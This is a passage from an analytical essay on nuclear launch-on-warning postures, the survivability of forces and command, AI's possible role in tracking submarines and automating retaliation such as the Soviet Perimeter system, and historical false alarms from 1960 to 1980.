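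William Odom, an Army officer on the White House staff, asked for the option's removal that autumn. He thought the warning system was not good enough to show that the ICBMs were under attack. He also objected to the targets, which were some conventional forces and Soviet silos that would already be empty. If a larger American strike followed a few minutes later, explosions from the first missiles would destroy many of the warheads arriving behind them. Odom's memo probably went no further than his superior, Zbigniew Brzezinski. Within weeks, a false alarm at the North American warning centre appeared to show a Soviet attack, and in 1980 Iklé warned publicly that the risk of accidental war was growing.

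Odom's point about targets weakens the deterrence argument more than the debate over sensors does, because launching a missile before it can be destroyed achieves little if it hits an empty silo. During the 1980s, planners expanded the launch-on-warning option to include bombers and submarine missiles because Strategic Air Command said it could not meet the war plan's goals without them. Submarines at sea did not need to launch early to survive a Soviet attack. By then the option was serving another purpose, hitting Soviet targets quickly, and better protection for American missiles would not have removed that reason for haste.

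President Reagan kept American policy ambiguous. Under National Security Decision Directive 13 (NSDD-13), the United States would not rely on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", but it would leave Soviet planners very uncertain about how it might respond. It would be ready to launch its recallable bombers on warning. The directive kept Brown's deterrent without committing the United States to launch its missiles on warning. Gerard Smith, who led the US delegation to the 1970 arms talks, had accepted that Soviet uncertainty might help deter an attack, but he thought it more dangerous for Moscow to misunderstand American policy. A Soviet leader who believed the United States would launch on warning also had to fear that a false alarm could trigger an American attack.

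### Hardening, moving and hiding

A silo protects a missile with concrete and steel, so an attacker has to land a warhead almost on top of it to destroy the missile. The silo also keeps the missile in easy contact with its commanders and ready to fire within minutes. But the attacker knows where the silo is, so it offers less protection as enemy missiles become more accurate. If an attacker aims two warheads at each of 400 silos, and each warhead has an 80% chance of destroying its target, about 16 missiles survive. If the chance is 50%, about 100 survive.

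Experts still disagree about how vulnerable American silos are, because so much depends on these chances. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) cites simulations by MIT researchers in which hundreds of Minuteman missiles would probably survive a first strike. It adds that the United States might have more warheads per target afterwards than before, since many Russian silos would be empty. For 200 of 400 missiles to survive two warheads each, each warhead would have to fail about 70% of the time, so the result probably assumes a lighter attack or rather unreliable Russian weapons. If the result is right, launching early saves much less than its supporters thought in the 1970s.

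Hardening can also allow missiles to launch quickly after the first explosions, so they do not have to launch on warning alone. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, told the National Security Archive that Soviet ICBMs could launch two and a half to three minutes after withstanding a nuclear strike, with ninety seconds for a pause and sixty for the launch.

Mobile missiles rely on the attacker not knowing where they are. Russia and China carry some of their missiles on large trucks that hide in tunnels or under netting and move at night or under cloud. The United States has never put nuclear missiles on its roads because the public would not accept them, according to Sam Winter-Levy, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, in a 2025 interview with the non-profit 80,000 Hours.

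Submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to find, and the United Kingdom relies on them entirely. A submarine at sea can survive an attack on its home country and fire days later. However, seawater blocks most radio signals, so a hidden submarine is harder to reach than a silo. A country that moves its missiles to sea can wait longer before deciding whether to fire, but it can't transmit orders as quickly or reliably.

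### Launch postures today

The United States has both submarines that can wait and ICBMs that can launch quickly. Falcone and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the president still had the option to launch under attack. They say the launch sequence takes at least five minutes, which leaves about twenty-five for everything else in an ICBM attack. As a candidate, George W. Bush warned that keeping so many weapons on high alert might create unacceptable risks, and Barack Obama called for a smaller role for launch under attack. Neither changed the posture, and the National Security Archive suggests that they may have wanted to avoid a fight with the Pentagon.

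Falcone and colleagues want to replace launch on warning with "decide under attack", an idea from the retired admiral James Winnefeld. On receiving a warning, the president could order a delayed strike. The forces would carry it out even if he died or lost contact, but he could cancel it if the alarm proved false. This removes some of the pressure to choose at once, but a cancellation might fail to get through. Falcone and colleagues partly acknowledge this danger when they discuss an attacker who fakes a warning and then disrupts communications. Missiles destroyed in their silos during the delay also couldn't be used, so the idea works best for submarines, which would survive the attack anyway.

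Russia's posture is less certain. In October 2018 President Putin told a conference that Russia would retaliate once its warning system had confirmed an attack, which the National Security Archive reads as strong evidence of launch on warning. Blair believed that launch on warning had become central to Soviet strategy as the warning systems improved, while Podvig thinks the Soviet Union had no such posture. The disagreement affects how we judge the danger of false alarms, but both men relied on interviews and fragments of the Soviet archives.

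China long seemed content with a small force that it kept hidden and could use after an attack. The historian Francis Gavin thinks it was relatively relaxed until quite recently about facing two rivals with far larger arsenals. US defence officials have said for several years that China is now moving towards launch on warning, with new silos and early-warning satellites. China's government discloses little about its procedures, so outsiders have to infer them mostly from what it builds. The silos might hold missiles for a quick launch, or they might simply force an attacker to use more warheads.

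All three countries are enlarging or upgrading their forces. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, writes that they are trying to close what each sees as gaps in its deterrent, partly by deploying more strategic weapons. More weapons do not necessarily give leaders more time to decide. A few more submarines at sea reduce the pressure to launch, but a hundred new missiles that an enemy can find and destroy may add to it.

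### Second-strike confidence and the use of AI

Horowitz predicts that governments confident in their second strike will take fewer risks with AI. The threshold model supports this prediction, because a few extra minutes are worth less when most of the force would survive. He expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to be more tempted by automation than states whose forces are more likely to survive an attack. He thinks American confidence in its second strike helps explain why senior US officials have sounded unenthusiastic about AI in the most sensitive parts of the nuclear system. In 2016, for instance, the general in charge of the Air Force's nuclear bombers said he wanted a crew on board the new B-21.

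Russia does not fit this explanation well. It has submarines, silos and mobile missiles, yet it has pursued Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear torpedo, and Russian sources have talked about uncrewed nuclear bombers. Horowitz attributes this interest to Russia's weakness in conventional forces, which may make it rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. If that plausible account is right, the safety of Russia's nuclear force does not by itself explain its interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons.

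He also suggests that autocrats may automate because they do not trust their soldiers to obey a launch order. North Korea is both vulnerable and autocratic, so if it adopts dangerous automation, researchers will not be able to tell from that case whether vulnerability or autocracy mattered. A better test would compare states that have similar governments but forces that are not equally secure, or follow one state as its forces become more secure. Such a test may never be possible, because there are only nine nuclear-armed states and most of them hide how they use software.

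The prediction also depends on governments keeping their confidence. Horowitz himself points out that AI could weaken it by helping an enemy find submarines and mobile launchers, or by speeding up conventional war until leaders fear losing before they can consider using nuclear weapons. In either case, a government might adopt launch on warning or let officers fire without asking the leader.

### Whether AI can find submarines and mobile missiles

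Submarines are quiet and can hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Radar does not work through seawater, and only low-frequency sound travels far. Winter-Levy thinks AI would help mainly by combining weak signals. Software could compare sonar with the small magnetic disturbances a steel hull causes and with radar images of faint wakes on the surface. Underwater drones might carry some of the sensors, especially at narrow passages such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain.

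Horowitz doubts that this would make the oceans transparent. Small drones have little power and cannot easily report what they find without revealing themselves, and monitoring even the known passages would require a very large number of sensors. Better AI will not solve these problems without better batteries and electronics. The submarine's owner can also respond with jamming, decoys that play recordings of a submarine, or its own sensors around the waters where its boats patrol.

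An attacker also has to find every boat at about the same time. If it has a 90% chance of locating each of ten submarines at sea, and the chances are independent, it will find all ten only about 35% of the time. At 99% per boat, it still has nearly a one-in-ten chance of missing at least one, and Winter-Levy says a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. Assuming independence probably makes the task look harder than it is, because a new method that works against one submarine may also work against its sister ships.

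Mobile launchers are easier to look for. Governments already have more satellite images and intercepted signals than analysts can review. China has also shown its launchers in public parades, so there are pictures to train recognition software on. Winter-Levy considers the search a fairly ordinary pattern-recognition problem.

A mobile launcher can move away after a satellite or aircraft captures an image of it and before a missile arrives. Suppose the launcher travels at 40 kilometres an hour, analysts need half an hour to spot it in the image, and the missile takes another half hour to arrive. The launcher could then be anywhere within 40 kilometres of its position in the image, an area of about 5,000 square kilometres. If AI cuts the analysis to one minute, the area falls to about 1,300 square kilometres, and the attacker needs far fewer warheads to cover it. But AI does not shorten the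 missile's flight, so considerable uncertainty remains unless the attacker can track the launcher continuously and redirect the missile on its way.

The defender can enlarge the area again without much technology. A launcher that moves twice as fast could be anywhere in an area four times as large. Launchers have to use roads or firm ground, so the actual areas are smaller, but speed still helps. Lalwani also lists nets over roads, decoy vehicles and, in a war, attacks on the satellites.

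AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* takes the threat more seriously. It argues that an attacker with accurate, current positions would find mobile launchers easy to destroy, and that one with a working missile defence might not need to destroy every weapon. Both points are correct, but the attacker would have to get all the positions at once, then intercept whatever the attack missed with a defence that has never faced a large salvo. The Foundation for American Innovation, which published a piece under the same title, accepts that a disarming strike is nearly impossible today.

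A sudden lead is the more worrying possibility. Historians have found that the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines much better from the 1960s to the 1980s than most people realised, because the boats were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters. Winter-Levy says the advantage never came close to allowing a disarming strike, and the Soviet Union eventually adapted. If AI progress became very rapid, a rival might not have time to adapt, and Lalwani agrees that this could change the calculation. Even then, no navy can test in advance whether it could sink every enemy submarine at once, so a president would have to trust a program's prediction that it would succeed.

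AI seems unlikely to let one large nuclear power disarm another in the next decade or so. But a defender may lower its launch threshold as soon as it seriously doubts that its forces would survive, whereas an attacker needs to be nearly certain of success before it risks its cities on a first strike. In the model, a government that lowers its estimate of the surviving share from 95% to 50% should lower its threshold from 0.95 to 0.67 if *F* equals *V*, even if the new estimate is wrong. Exaggerated claims that AI can track submarines could therefore make leaders think they have less time to decide, even if no one has found any.

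### Critics of Schelling's idea of stability

Schelling's argument led to a broader idea of stability, in which two countries are safest when neither can destroy the other's forces by striking first. In *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, Gavin (2026) questions the history behind this idea. Schelling and his colleagues worried about accidental war partly because they believed that mobilisation timetables had forced Europe into war in 1914. Most historians now think that governments made a deliberate political choice to fight that war. Gavin finds little evidence that accidents, surprise attacks or military pressures have been the main cause of any modern war.

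This is a fair warning against treating military hardware as the cause of every crisis, but it is weaker evidence about nuclear alarms, because no government in 1914 could lose its means of retaliation in half an hour. Gavin's argument applies better to the president's estimate of *p*, because a political settlement can make an attack seem so unlikely that leaders dismiss an alarm even if their missiles are vulnerable. He points out that Washington and Moscow reached an understanding over Germany in 1963, while the United States was still far ahead in nuclear weapons, and that relations worsened in the 1970s after the arms treaties meant to stabilize the nuclear balance.

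Gavin also finds that Schelling did not always want to reduce the risk of war. In July 1961, less than a year after the article on accidental war first appeared, Schelling advised President Kennedy on the crisis over West Berlin. He wrote that if the United States used nuclear weapons there, it should use them to raise the risk for the Soviet Union, and destroying the target would be incidental. Nitze later asked what would happen when the Soviets answered three explosions with six and the Americans answered with twelve. He thought somebody would sooner or later decide to strike first with everything. Schelling's advice depended on Soviet leaders recognising a limited strike as a message and staying calm at the moment when, in his earlier article, he had expected leaders to be most frightened.

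The United States had reason to want a stable nuclear balance but also some risk of escalation. It had promised to defend West Germany against larger Soviet armies, if necessary by using nuclear weapons first. If neither superpower could escape retaliation, that promise became harder to believe, and West Germany might have wanted a bomb of its own. A force that can survive an attack protects the country that owns it but does much less to reassure an ally that fears invasion.

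This also complicates Horowitz's prediction. After the arms treaties of 1972, the United States had some of the safest nuclear forces in the world and was confident in its own second strike. It still undermined the Soviet second strike by spending heavily on accurate missiles, such as the MX and the Trident D-5, that could threaten Soviet silos. A government might similarly keep AI well away from its own launch decisions while using it to hunt another country's forces, which would put the other country under pressure to launch on warning. Horowitz mentions Task Force Ocean, a US Navy research programme that set out to train software to track submarines better than people can.

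## Automated nuclear retaliation and the survival of command

A missile that survives an attack is useless if nobody can order its launch. An attacker can therefore leave most of the weapons alone and try to kill the leaders who would give the order, or cut the communication links that would carry it. Strategists call this decapitation. Stronger silos do not prevent it, and even a submarine that nobody can find may not receive the order to launch.

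The threshold model in the previous section assumed that surviving weapons could still receive orders. If we drop that assumption, we multiply *s*, the share of the force that survives, by the chance that an order gets through after the attack. For the case where *F* equals *V*, the table shows how sure of an attack a president should be before launching at once.

| Share of the force that survives | Order gets through 20% of the time | 50% | 90% | Always |
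|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 95% | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.95 |

A country that wants to be able to wait before responding to an alarm needs weapons that would survive an attack and communications that would still carry orders to them. A president whose weapons would nearly all survive, but whose orders would reach them only one time in five, has almost as much reason to hurry as one whose missiles are mostly exposed. Better communications also do little for a force the enemy can destroy.

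### How weak American command was

In 1982, historians for the US Joint Chiefs of Staff completed a top secret study of the links between the president and the nuclear forces. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Pentagon History Provides Hair-Raising Scenarios of U.S. Vulnerabilities to Nuclear Attack* (2012) summarises the study and related documents. In 1960, Pentagon analysts had described the command system as fragile and highly vulnerable to a surprise attack. In 1971, they found that a small part of the Soviet arsenal could disable the worldwide command network. High-altitude nuclear explosions could paralyse communications with an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that damages electronics. Warning time could fall to as little as seven minutes.

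Strategic Air Command expected the Pentagon's command centre to be lost in a nuclear attack. The president's emergency command aircraft was vulnerable to the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion. In 1978 the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, concluded that during an attack a president in Washington could command the forces until he was killed or try to escape, but not both.

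Launching early would not reliably solve the problem. A 1981 Joint Chiefs study found that if an enemy struck the command system first, the chance of carrying out a launch under attack would be low for submarines as well as bombers and ICBMs.

These studies show that the system was weak, but not that the Soviet Union could have exploited its weakness. William Burr, who edited the documents, asks whether American claims about Soviet capabilities were alarmist, since Soviet missile submarines in the Atlantic were vulnerable to the US Navy. Some analysts also wanted money for repairs, and one major study early in the Reagan administration proposed improvements costing more than $14 billion.

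Carter and Reagan both spent heavily on command links, but doubts persisted. In 1986 the Los Angeles Times' *Panic at the Pentagon* reported that Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman officer, had apparently found the communications system still frighteningly vulnerable to decapitation. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much has changed since. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* lists regular American tests, including simulated Minuteman launches twice a year. But the results are classified and the public does not know the overall chance that an order would get through, so the right column of the table is guesswork.

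### Command posts, delegation and automation

Governments have tried three remedies. One is to build command posts that can survive, such as aircraft, deep bunkers and vehicles that keep moving. Their great advantage is that they leave the decision with the president or a lawful successor, but somebody with authority has to reach them in time.

A president can also delegate authority in advance. As late as 1968, according to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (2012), the United States had plans for an automatic all-out nuclear response if the president died or disappeared during an attack. The response would have struck both the Soviet Union and China, even if only one of them had attacked. President Johnson changed the policy that October. In Britain's more cautious form of delegation, each prime minister writes sealed letters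 telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack destroys the government.

Delegation lets commanders act without relying on a vulnerable communications link at the last moment, but it gives more people the power to start or widen a nuclear war. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, the host Jordan Schneider asks how far down authority should pass once the president and vice-president are dead, and whether it should end up with a 35-year-old officer in West Germany. Chris McGuire, a former US official who worked on nuclear arms control, answers that a person must make the initial decision to use nuclear weapons. Once that decision is made, he expects governments to delegate a great deal, perhaps to machines as well.

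The third remedy is automation. Sensors and software can detect that an attack has happened and that the leaders are silent, then pass on the leaders' authority or send the launch order. The Soviet Union took automation furthest.

### How Perimeter was meant to work

Soviet leaders had much the same fears as American ones. The National Security Archive, drawing on interviews with former Soviet officers and officials, writes that they were deeply worried about a US first strike on their command system. Their answer was Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, which the Soviet Union first tested in 1984. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, and Horowitz in his own article give broadly similar accounts of it, which combine into five steps:

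1. Soviet leaders activate the system, probably in a crisis when they fear losing control of their forces.
2. Sensors monitor radiation, ground tremors and air pressure for signs that a nuclear weapon has exploded on Soviet territory.
3. If the sensors register an explosion, the system checks for a working link to the General Staff, the high command of the armed forces.
4. If nobody answers, the system treats the leadership as dead and transfers launch authority to a duty crew in a protected bunker.
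5. The crew fires command rockets, which carry radio transmitters instead of warheads and broadcast the launch order to the surviving forces as they fly.

Accounts differ on how much of this was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz describe a lower-level official in the bunker who receives the authority to launch, and they call the system semi-autonomous. Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, cite the journalist David Hoffman's description of a process that became "ultrafast and automated" once the leadership had given the order. In a later article, Lowther and McGiffin mention neither the explosion sensors nor the crew, and say that loss of contact leads to the launch of the command rockets. That version would be much more dangerous than the five-step version, which requires both an explosion and loss of contact, because a broken cable or a jammed radio could set it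 off.

The duty crew may also have been a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Officers in a sealed bunker would have had little information except from the system itself. They could have refused to fire, but they had no obvious way to check whether the system was wrong.

Researchers also dispute whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed Perimeter. Lowther and McGiffin think it did, citing an interview in which Viktor Yesin, a former commander of Russia's missile forces, said the system was working and had been improved. Yesin was in a position to know, but Russian officers benefit if foreigners believe him. Schwartz and Horowitz say only that the system may still be active in some form. The best-supported conclusion is that the Soviet Union developed and tested such a system, and the least certain part is how it would have worked in a nuclear attack.

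The United States had a similar system. From the 1960s until 1991, the Air Force kept a few Minuteman missiles fitted with radio transmitters that could broadcast a launch order to forces that had lost their other links. Horowitz points out that a person had to start the American emergency message system, which then automatically delivered the order to commanders in the field. Unlike the American rockets, Perimeter was meant to replace missing leaders as well as broken communication links.

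### Whether Perimeter made it easier to wait

Perimeter may have been designed to give Soviet leaders more time to decide whether to launch. Suppose a satellite reports American missiles but the radars show nothing yet. A leader who expects to die in ten minutes, and thinks his forces won't retaliate once he is dead, has to decide at once. If he trusts Perimeter, he can activate it and wait, because a real attack will bring retaliation even if he is dead. If the alarm is false, there will be no explosion to trigger a launch.

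In the table, if 95% of the force would survive and Perimeter raised the chance of an order getting through from 20% to 90%, the threshold for launching at once would rise from 0.55 to 0.87. If only 10% would survive, the threshold would barely move. Perimeter could therefore help a leader with mobile missiles and hidden submarines much more than one who relied on exposed silos. In this role it adds resilience and reduces the need for speed, which is unusual for an automated weapon system.

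Nobody knows whether Soviet leaders would have behaved this way. A frightened leader might have activated Perimeter and still launched on warning. Or he might have distrusted a machine he had never seen work in a war.

The main objection is that the system could activate the chain by mistake. RAND researchers identify three main routes to an inadvertent nuclear conflict: a false indication of attack from Dead Hand, a false alarm from early-warning systems, and the escalation of a conventional war near Russia. Requiring two conditions reduces the risk. If the sensors had a one-in-1,000 chance of falsely reporting an explosion in a given year, and the link to the General Staff was down 1% of the time, the two would coincide about once in 100,000 years.

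That calculation works only if the two failures are independent. A terrorist bomb in Moscow, or an accident with a Soviet warhead there, would produce radiation, a tremor and a pressure wave, and could also kill the General Staff. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event defeats several supposedly separate safeguards. Perimeter's sensors would have correctly detected the explosion but could not have shown who caused it.

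The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, and Western researchers described it publicly only in the early 1990s. A secret system could reassure Soviet leaders, but it couldn't deter an American president from attacking them, because he would not have known that killing them wouldn't prevent retaliation.

Once the command rockets had broadcast their order, nobody could have recalled the missiles launched in response. If the General Staff had regained contact ten minutes later, it would have found a war under way that it might not have chosen. Retaliation after a government has been killed also leaves nobody on that side to accept a ceasefire. A prime minister's sealed letter has the same weakness, but a submarine commander can listen for news for hours or days before acting on the letter.

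### The American proposal

Lowther and McGiffin proposed an American equivalent in 2019. They argued that stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons were leaving the president too little time to detect an attack, choose a response and send the order. A hypersonic cruise missile, in one estimate they quote, might arrive six minutes after launch. They considered three other answers:

- building forces that could absorb a surprise attack, for instance by putting missiles on roads and railways;
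- striking first when intelligence showed that an attack was coming;
- placing American weapons near opponents' borders, so that they faced the same shortage of time and might agree to arms control.

Their fourth option was an AI system that would detect an attack, choose one of the responses the president had already approved and direct the forces to carry it out. They did not insist on this option, and said their main concern was that existing plans did not address the loss of time.

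In *Strangelove redux*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Field (2019) noted "eerie similarities" between Lowther and McGiffin's proposed system and the Soviet Perimeter. But Lowther and McGiffin themselves stressed a large difference. Their system would respond to its own assessment of incoming missiles, whereas Perimeter, in most accounts, waited for nuclear explosions and the silence of the leadership. The American version could fire while the president was alive and reachable, before any warhead had landed. It is closer to automated launch on warning than to a dead hand, and it lacks the delay that makes Perimeter defensible.

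The two men developed the idea five years later in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. Soon after an election, the president would work through a range of possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warning data faster and show the president the chosen response that best fitted the attack. In automatic mode, the system would select and authorise that response itself. A president could switch to automatic mode in a crisis and tell the opponent.

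Lowther and McGiffin write that a president currently has less than ten minutes to absorb the warning and choose a response, and does not take part in the exercises that would prepare him. Thinking about the options in peacetime should lead to better decisions. But a president can do that, and even use the manual mode, without giving a machine the power to launch.

The main safeguard proposed for automatic mode is to give each task to several algorithms of different designs and involve a person if the algorithms disagree. Suppose each of three algorithms mistakes one harmless signal in a hundred for a launch. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together about one harmless signal in a million. If one error in ten comes from a shared cause, such as a faulty satellite that feeds all three, they will be wrong together about one in a thousand. Using different designs does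 little to prevent errors that come from shared inputs. And if the algorithms disagree, as they well might in a confused attack, the person who has to decide will use up the minutes that the system was supposed to save.

In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019) replied to the first article that the threat was not new. Russia's Avangard glider is slower than an ordinary ICBM over a long flight, and the Poseidon torpedo could not reach an inland target such as a bomber base in Nebraska. Submarine-launched cruise missiles could reach Washington, but they had been able to for decades. This is a good answer to the claim that new weapons have transformed the problem, but it is less reassuring about the old problem, since the Pentagon's own studies found that command was vulnerable to the older weapons too.

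O'Brien's argument about data was more persuasive. Lowther and McGiffin mentioned the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, though they recognised that a machine cannot learn nuclear war through repeated play. O'Brien noted that Go also differs from war because every piece on the board is visible. In a war, an opponent would feed false information to American sensors before destroying some of them, and a machine would have to choose a response using the information that remained. People would struggle with this too, but he saw no sign that a computer would do better.

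He preferred mobile command posts, duplicate communications, letters like the British ones, and mid-air refuelling so that the next presidential aircraft could stay up longer. None of these solves the dilemma of 1978, because a president still has to get to the aircraft. Together, though, they address the survival of command directly, and a mistake in any of them is unlikely to start a war. The automatic system addresses it by removing the president from the decision. It does not protect American cities, because firing missiles sooner does not stop the ones already coming.

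### The doomsday machine

A government may also want an automated launch system to support aggression. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, describe Perimeter as fundamentally defensive, but they worry that a state with an automated system could invade a neighbour and announce that a computer would launch a nuclear strike if anyone intervened.

In the classic thought experiment, from the film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union has built a doomsday machine that will destroy life on earth if anyone attacks the country with nuclear weapons, and nobody can switch it off. A threat to commit suicide is hard to believe from a person, who can change their mind at the last moment, but easier to believe if a machine that nobody can stop will carry it out. Theorists compare this to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and one throws the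 steering wheel out of the window so that the other has to swerve.

A little arithmetic shows both the attraction and the price. Let *G* be what the threatened country gains by intervening and *L* what it loses in a nuclear strike. Let *c* be the chance of a strike if it intervenes, and *a* the chance that the machine fires by accident if it does not. Intervening looks better only if

*G* > (*c* − *a*)*L*.

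Suppose *G* is a tenth of *L*. If a human leader makes the threat and has a 5% chance of carrying it out, the other country should intervene. If a machine raises that chance, *c*, to 50% but also has a 5% chance of firing by accident, the other country should hold back. The threat then works, but both sides still face a 5% chance of accidental nuclear war.

An override would reduce *a*, because somebody could stop a mistaken launch. It would also reduce *c*, because the same person could decide not to carry out the threat. The machine makes the threat credible by removing the chance to correct a mistake. No design can avoid this trade-off, because an opponent who knows about the override will take it into account.

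### Testing automated threats on the public and on MPs

Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea in three survey experiments in the United Kingdom. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the scenario, President Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin would decide whether to launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically when Russia's early-warning systems detected the NATO attack, and British and American intelligence had confirmed that the AI system was switched on.

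Each person in the public samples saw one version, while the members of parliament (MPs) saw both in random order. The table shows the effect of the automated threat compared with the human one.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | about 1,060 | 117 |
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12 points higher | higher | no significant difference (about 39% in both) |
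| Willingness to defy the threat | lower | no significant difference | about 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | 13 points higher | higher | no significant difference |

In the first study, 20% of participants strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 11% for the human one. But automation did not produce a general wish to surrender, as between 42% and 47% still supported using missiles or aircraft to defend Estonia.

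The first study told participants that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. The researchers dropped that sentence from the second study because a real system might include an override. Participants still found the automated threat more credible, but it no longer had a significant effect on their willingness to defy it. This result fits the argument about overrides, but the researchers did not compare the two wordings in a single experiment, so the difference may be due to chance.

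The MPs' answers were the most puzzling, because they were less willing to defy the machine but did not think it more likely to fire. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less certain about an unfamiliar system that nobody could bargain with, or that they expected to find it easier to explain a retreat to voters. Both explanations are possible, but the study did not test them. Nine percentage points of 117 MPs is only ten or eleven people, and the average shift on the original seven-point scale was about a fifth of a point.

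Making the threat explicit affected the MPs more than automating it. After a vague warning from Putin, they put the chance of nuclear use at about 34%. An explicit threat raised this estimate by about four points, and automation added roughly half a point more. A leader who wanted to frighten them could therefore have got most of the effect on credibility from an explicit threat, without building an automated system.

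The experiments provide some evidence that automation can help a government coerce others, but they simplify the hardest part, which is making the threat believable. Participants learned from their own intelligence agencies that the system existed and was on. A real government would have to work out whether the opponent was bluffing or had kept a hidden way to switch the system off. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the threatening state could make its claim more believable with a demonstration or public and private statements. But a convincing demonstration might reveal which sensors trigger the launch, and an enemy who knows that has a better chance of disabling the system or setting it off.

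## False alarms and the time needed to check them

Waiting before responding to an alarm helps a government only if someone can use the time to check whether the attack is real. The threshold model left out such checks, but the first report of an attack can be completely wrong, and a few minutes may be enough to discover the error.

American warning staff made such checks every day. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted the conferences in which duty officers at the main command posts compared their data. Between January 1979 and June 1980, the officers held 3,703 routine conferences, almost seven a day, and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Four times they went on to a threat assessment conference, which brought in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Nobody called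 a missile attack conference, which would have brought in the president.

### The moon over Greenland, 1960

On 5 October 1960, a new American radar at Thule, Greenland, reported a Soviet missile attack. The cause was "echoes from the moon", according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which draws on *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning* (1975), a once top secret history by the Institute for Defense Analyses.

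A radar calculates an object's distance from the time its echo takes to return. An echo from a missile 4,000 kilometres away takes about 0.03 seconds, and one from the moon about 2.6 seconds. By the time the moon's echo arrives, the radar has sent out many more pulses, and its computer can mistake the echo for that of a more recent pulse, which makes the moon seem as close as a missile. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, reports that a false missile warning caused by this error came with a certainty of 99.9%.

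*History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, Ray's Air Force history of the radar network, helps explain why the system was so prone to false alarms. Thule had officially entered service four days earlier with four search radars but no tracking radar, which was meant to reduce false alarms. The Air Force had postponed the tracking radar to save money and did not finish building one until July 1961. The network's Alaskan site had no working radars until March 1961, so it could not be used to check Thule's warning either.

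According to the National Security Archive, staff quickly understood that the report was false. *Kronologi over fredssagen og international politik 5 Oktober 1960*, a chronology by the Danish peace group Det danske Fredsakademi, quotes a more frightening version in which crews fuelled missiles, officers put their fingers on buttons, and twenty minutes passed before anyone thought of the moon. This version is hard to believe because Thule's minimum warning was fifteen minutes, so real missiles might have landed before the twenty minutes were up.

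A system built to launch on the first report would have fired based on a report from one site that had been in service for four days.

### Test data on live screens, 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching, according to the National Security Archive. The same attack appeared at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon's command centre. Staff had been testing NORAD's computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulated data had somehow reached the live warning display.

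NORAD's investigators never confirmed newspaper reports that somebody had loaded the wrong tape. Hartinger (1980), the NORAD commander, told the head of the Air Force that months of testing had not reproduced the fault, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

Ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not aboard. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, says that missile crews went on their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. After six minutes the satellites still showed no missiles, and leaders decided against retaliation. NORAD officers later told Senator Hart that almost from the start they had seen "a very high probability" that the warning was false.

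An automatic launch system connected to the screens at the three command posts would have fired before the satellite data could stop it. Comparing the screens would not have helped, because they all showed the same simulated attack.

The best-known story about this alarm may be about a different one. Robert Gates, a White House aide who later ran the CIA, wrote that William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to say that 250 Soviet missiles were coming, then called again to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling President Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing.

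The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the call to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. June seems more likely, because that alarm began shortly before 2:30 a.m. and Odom recorded listening to the conference call. But Gates also mentions exercise tapes, which fit the November date, so he or Brzezinski may have combined the two events. Whichever date is right, the false report nearly reached the president, who would still have had to decide whether to launch.

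*NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, called the failure preventable. NORAD had asked for a separate computer for testing but was refused for lack of funds. It got a separate test site only after the false alarm.

### A faulty chip, 1980

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to show that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In June 1980, a 46-cent chip apparently began changing some of the zeros to twos. The chip was in the equipment that prepared outgoing messages, so the sensors and NORAD's own analysis showed nothing wrong. NORAD also had no display of the messages it was sending.

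*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) reconstructs the events of 3 June from declassified documents that differ on some details.

| Minutes after the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Strategic Air Command's screen shows 2 submarine missiles, then 200 after eighteen seconds |
| 2 | Its duty controller orders bomber crews to start their engines |
| 3 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
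| 6 | Strategic Air Command's screen shows 2,020 ICBMs |
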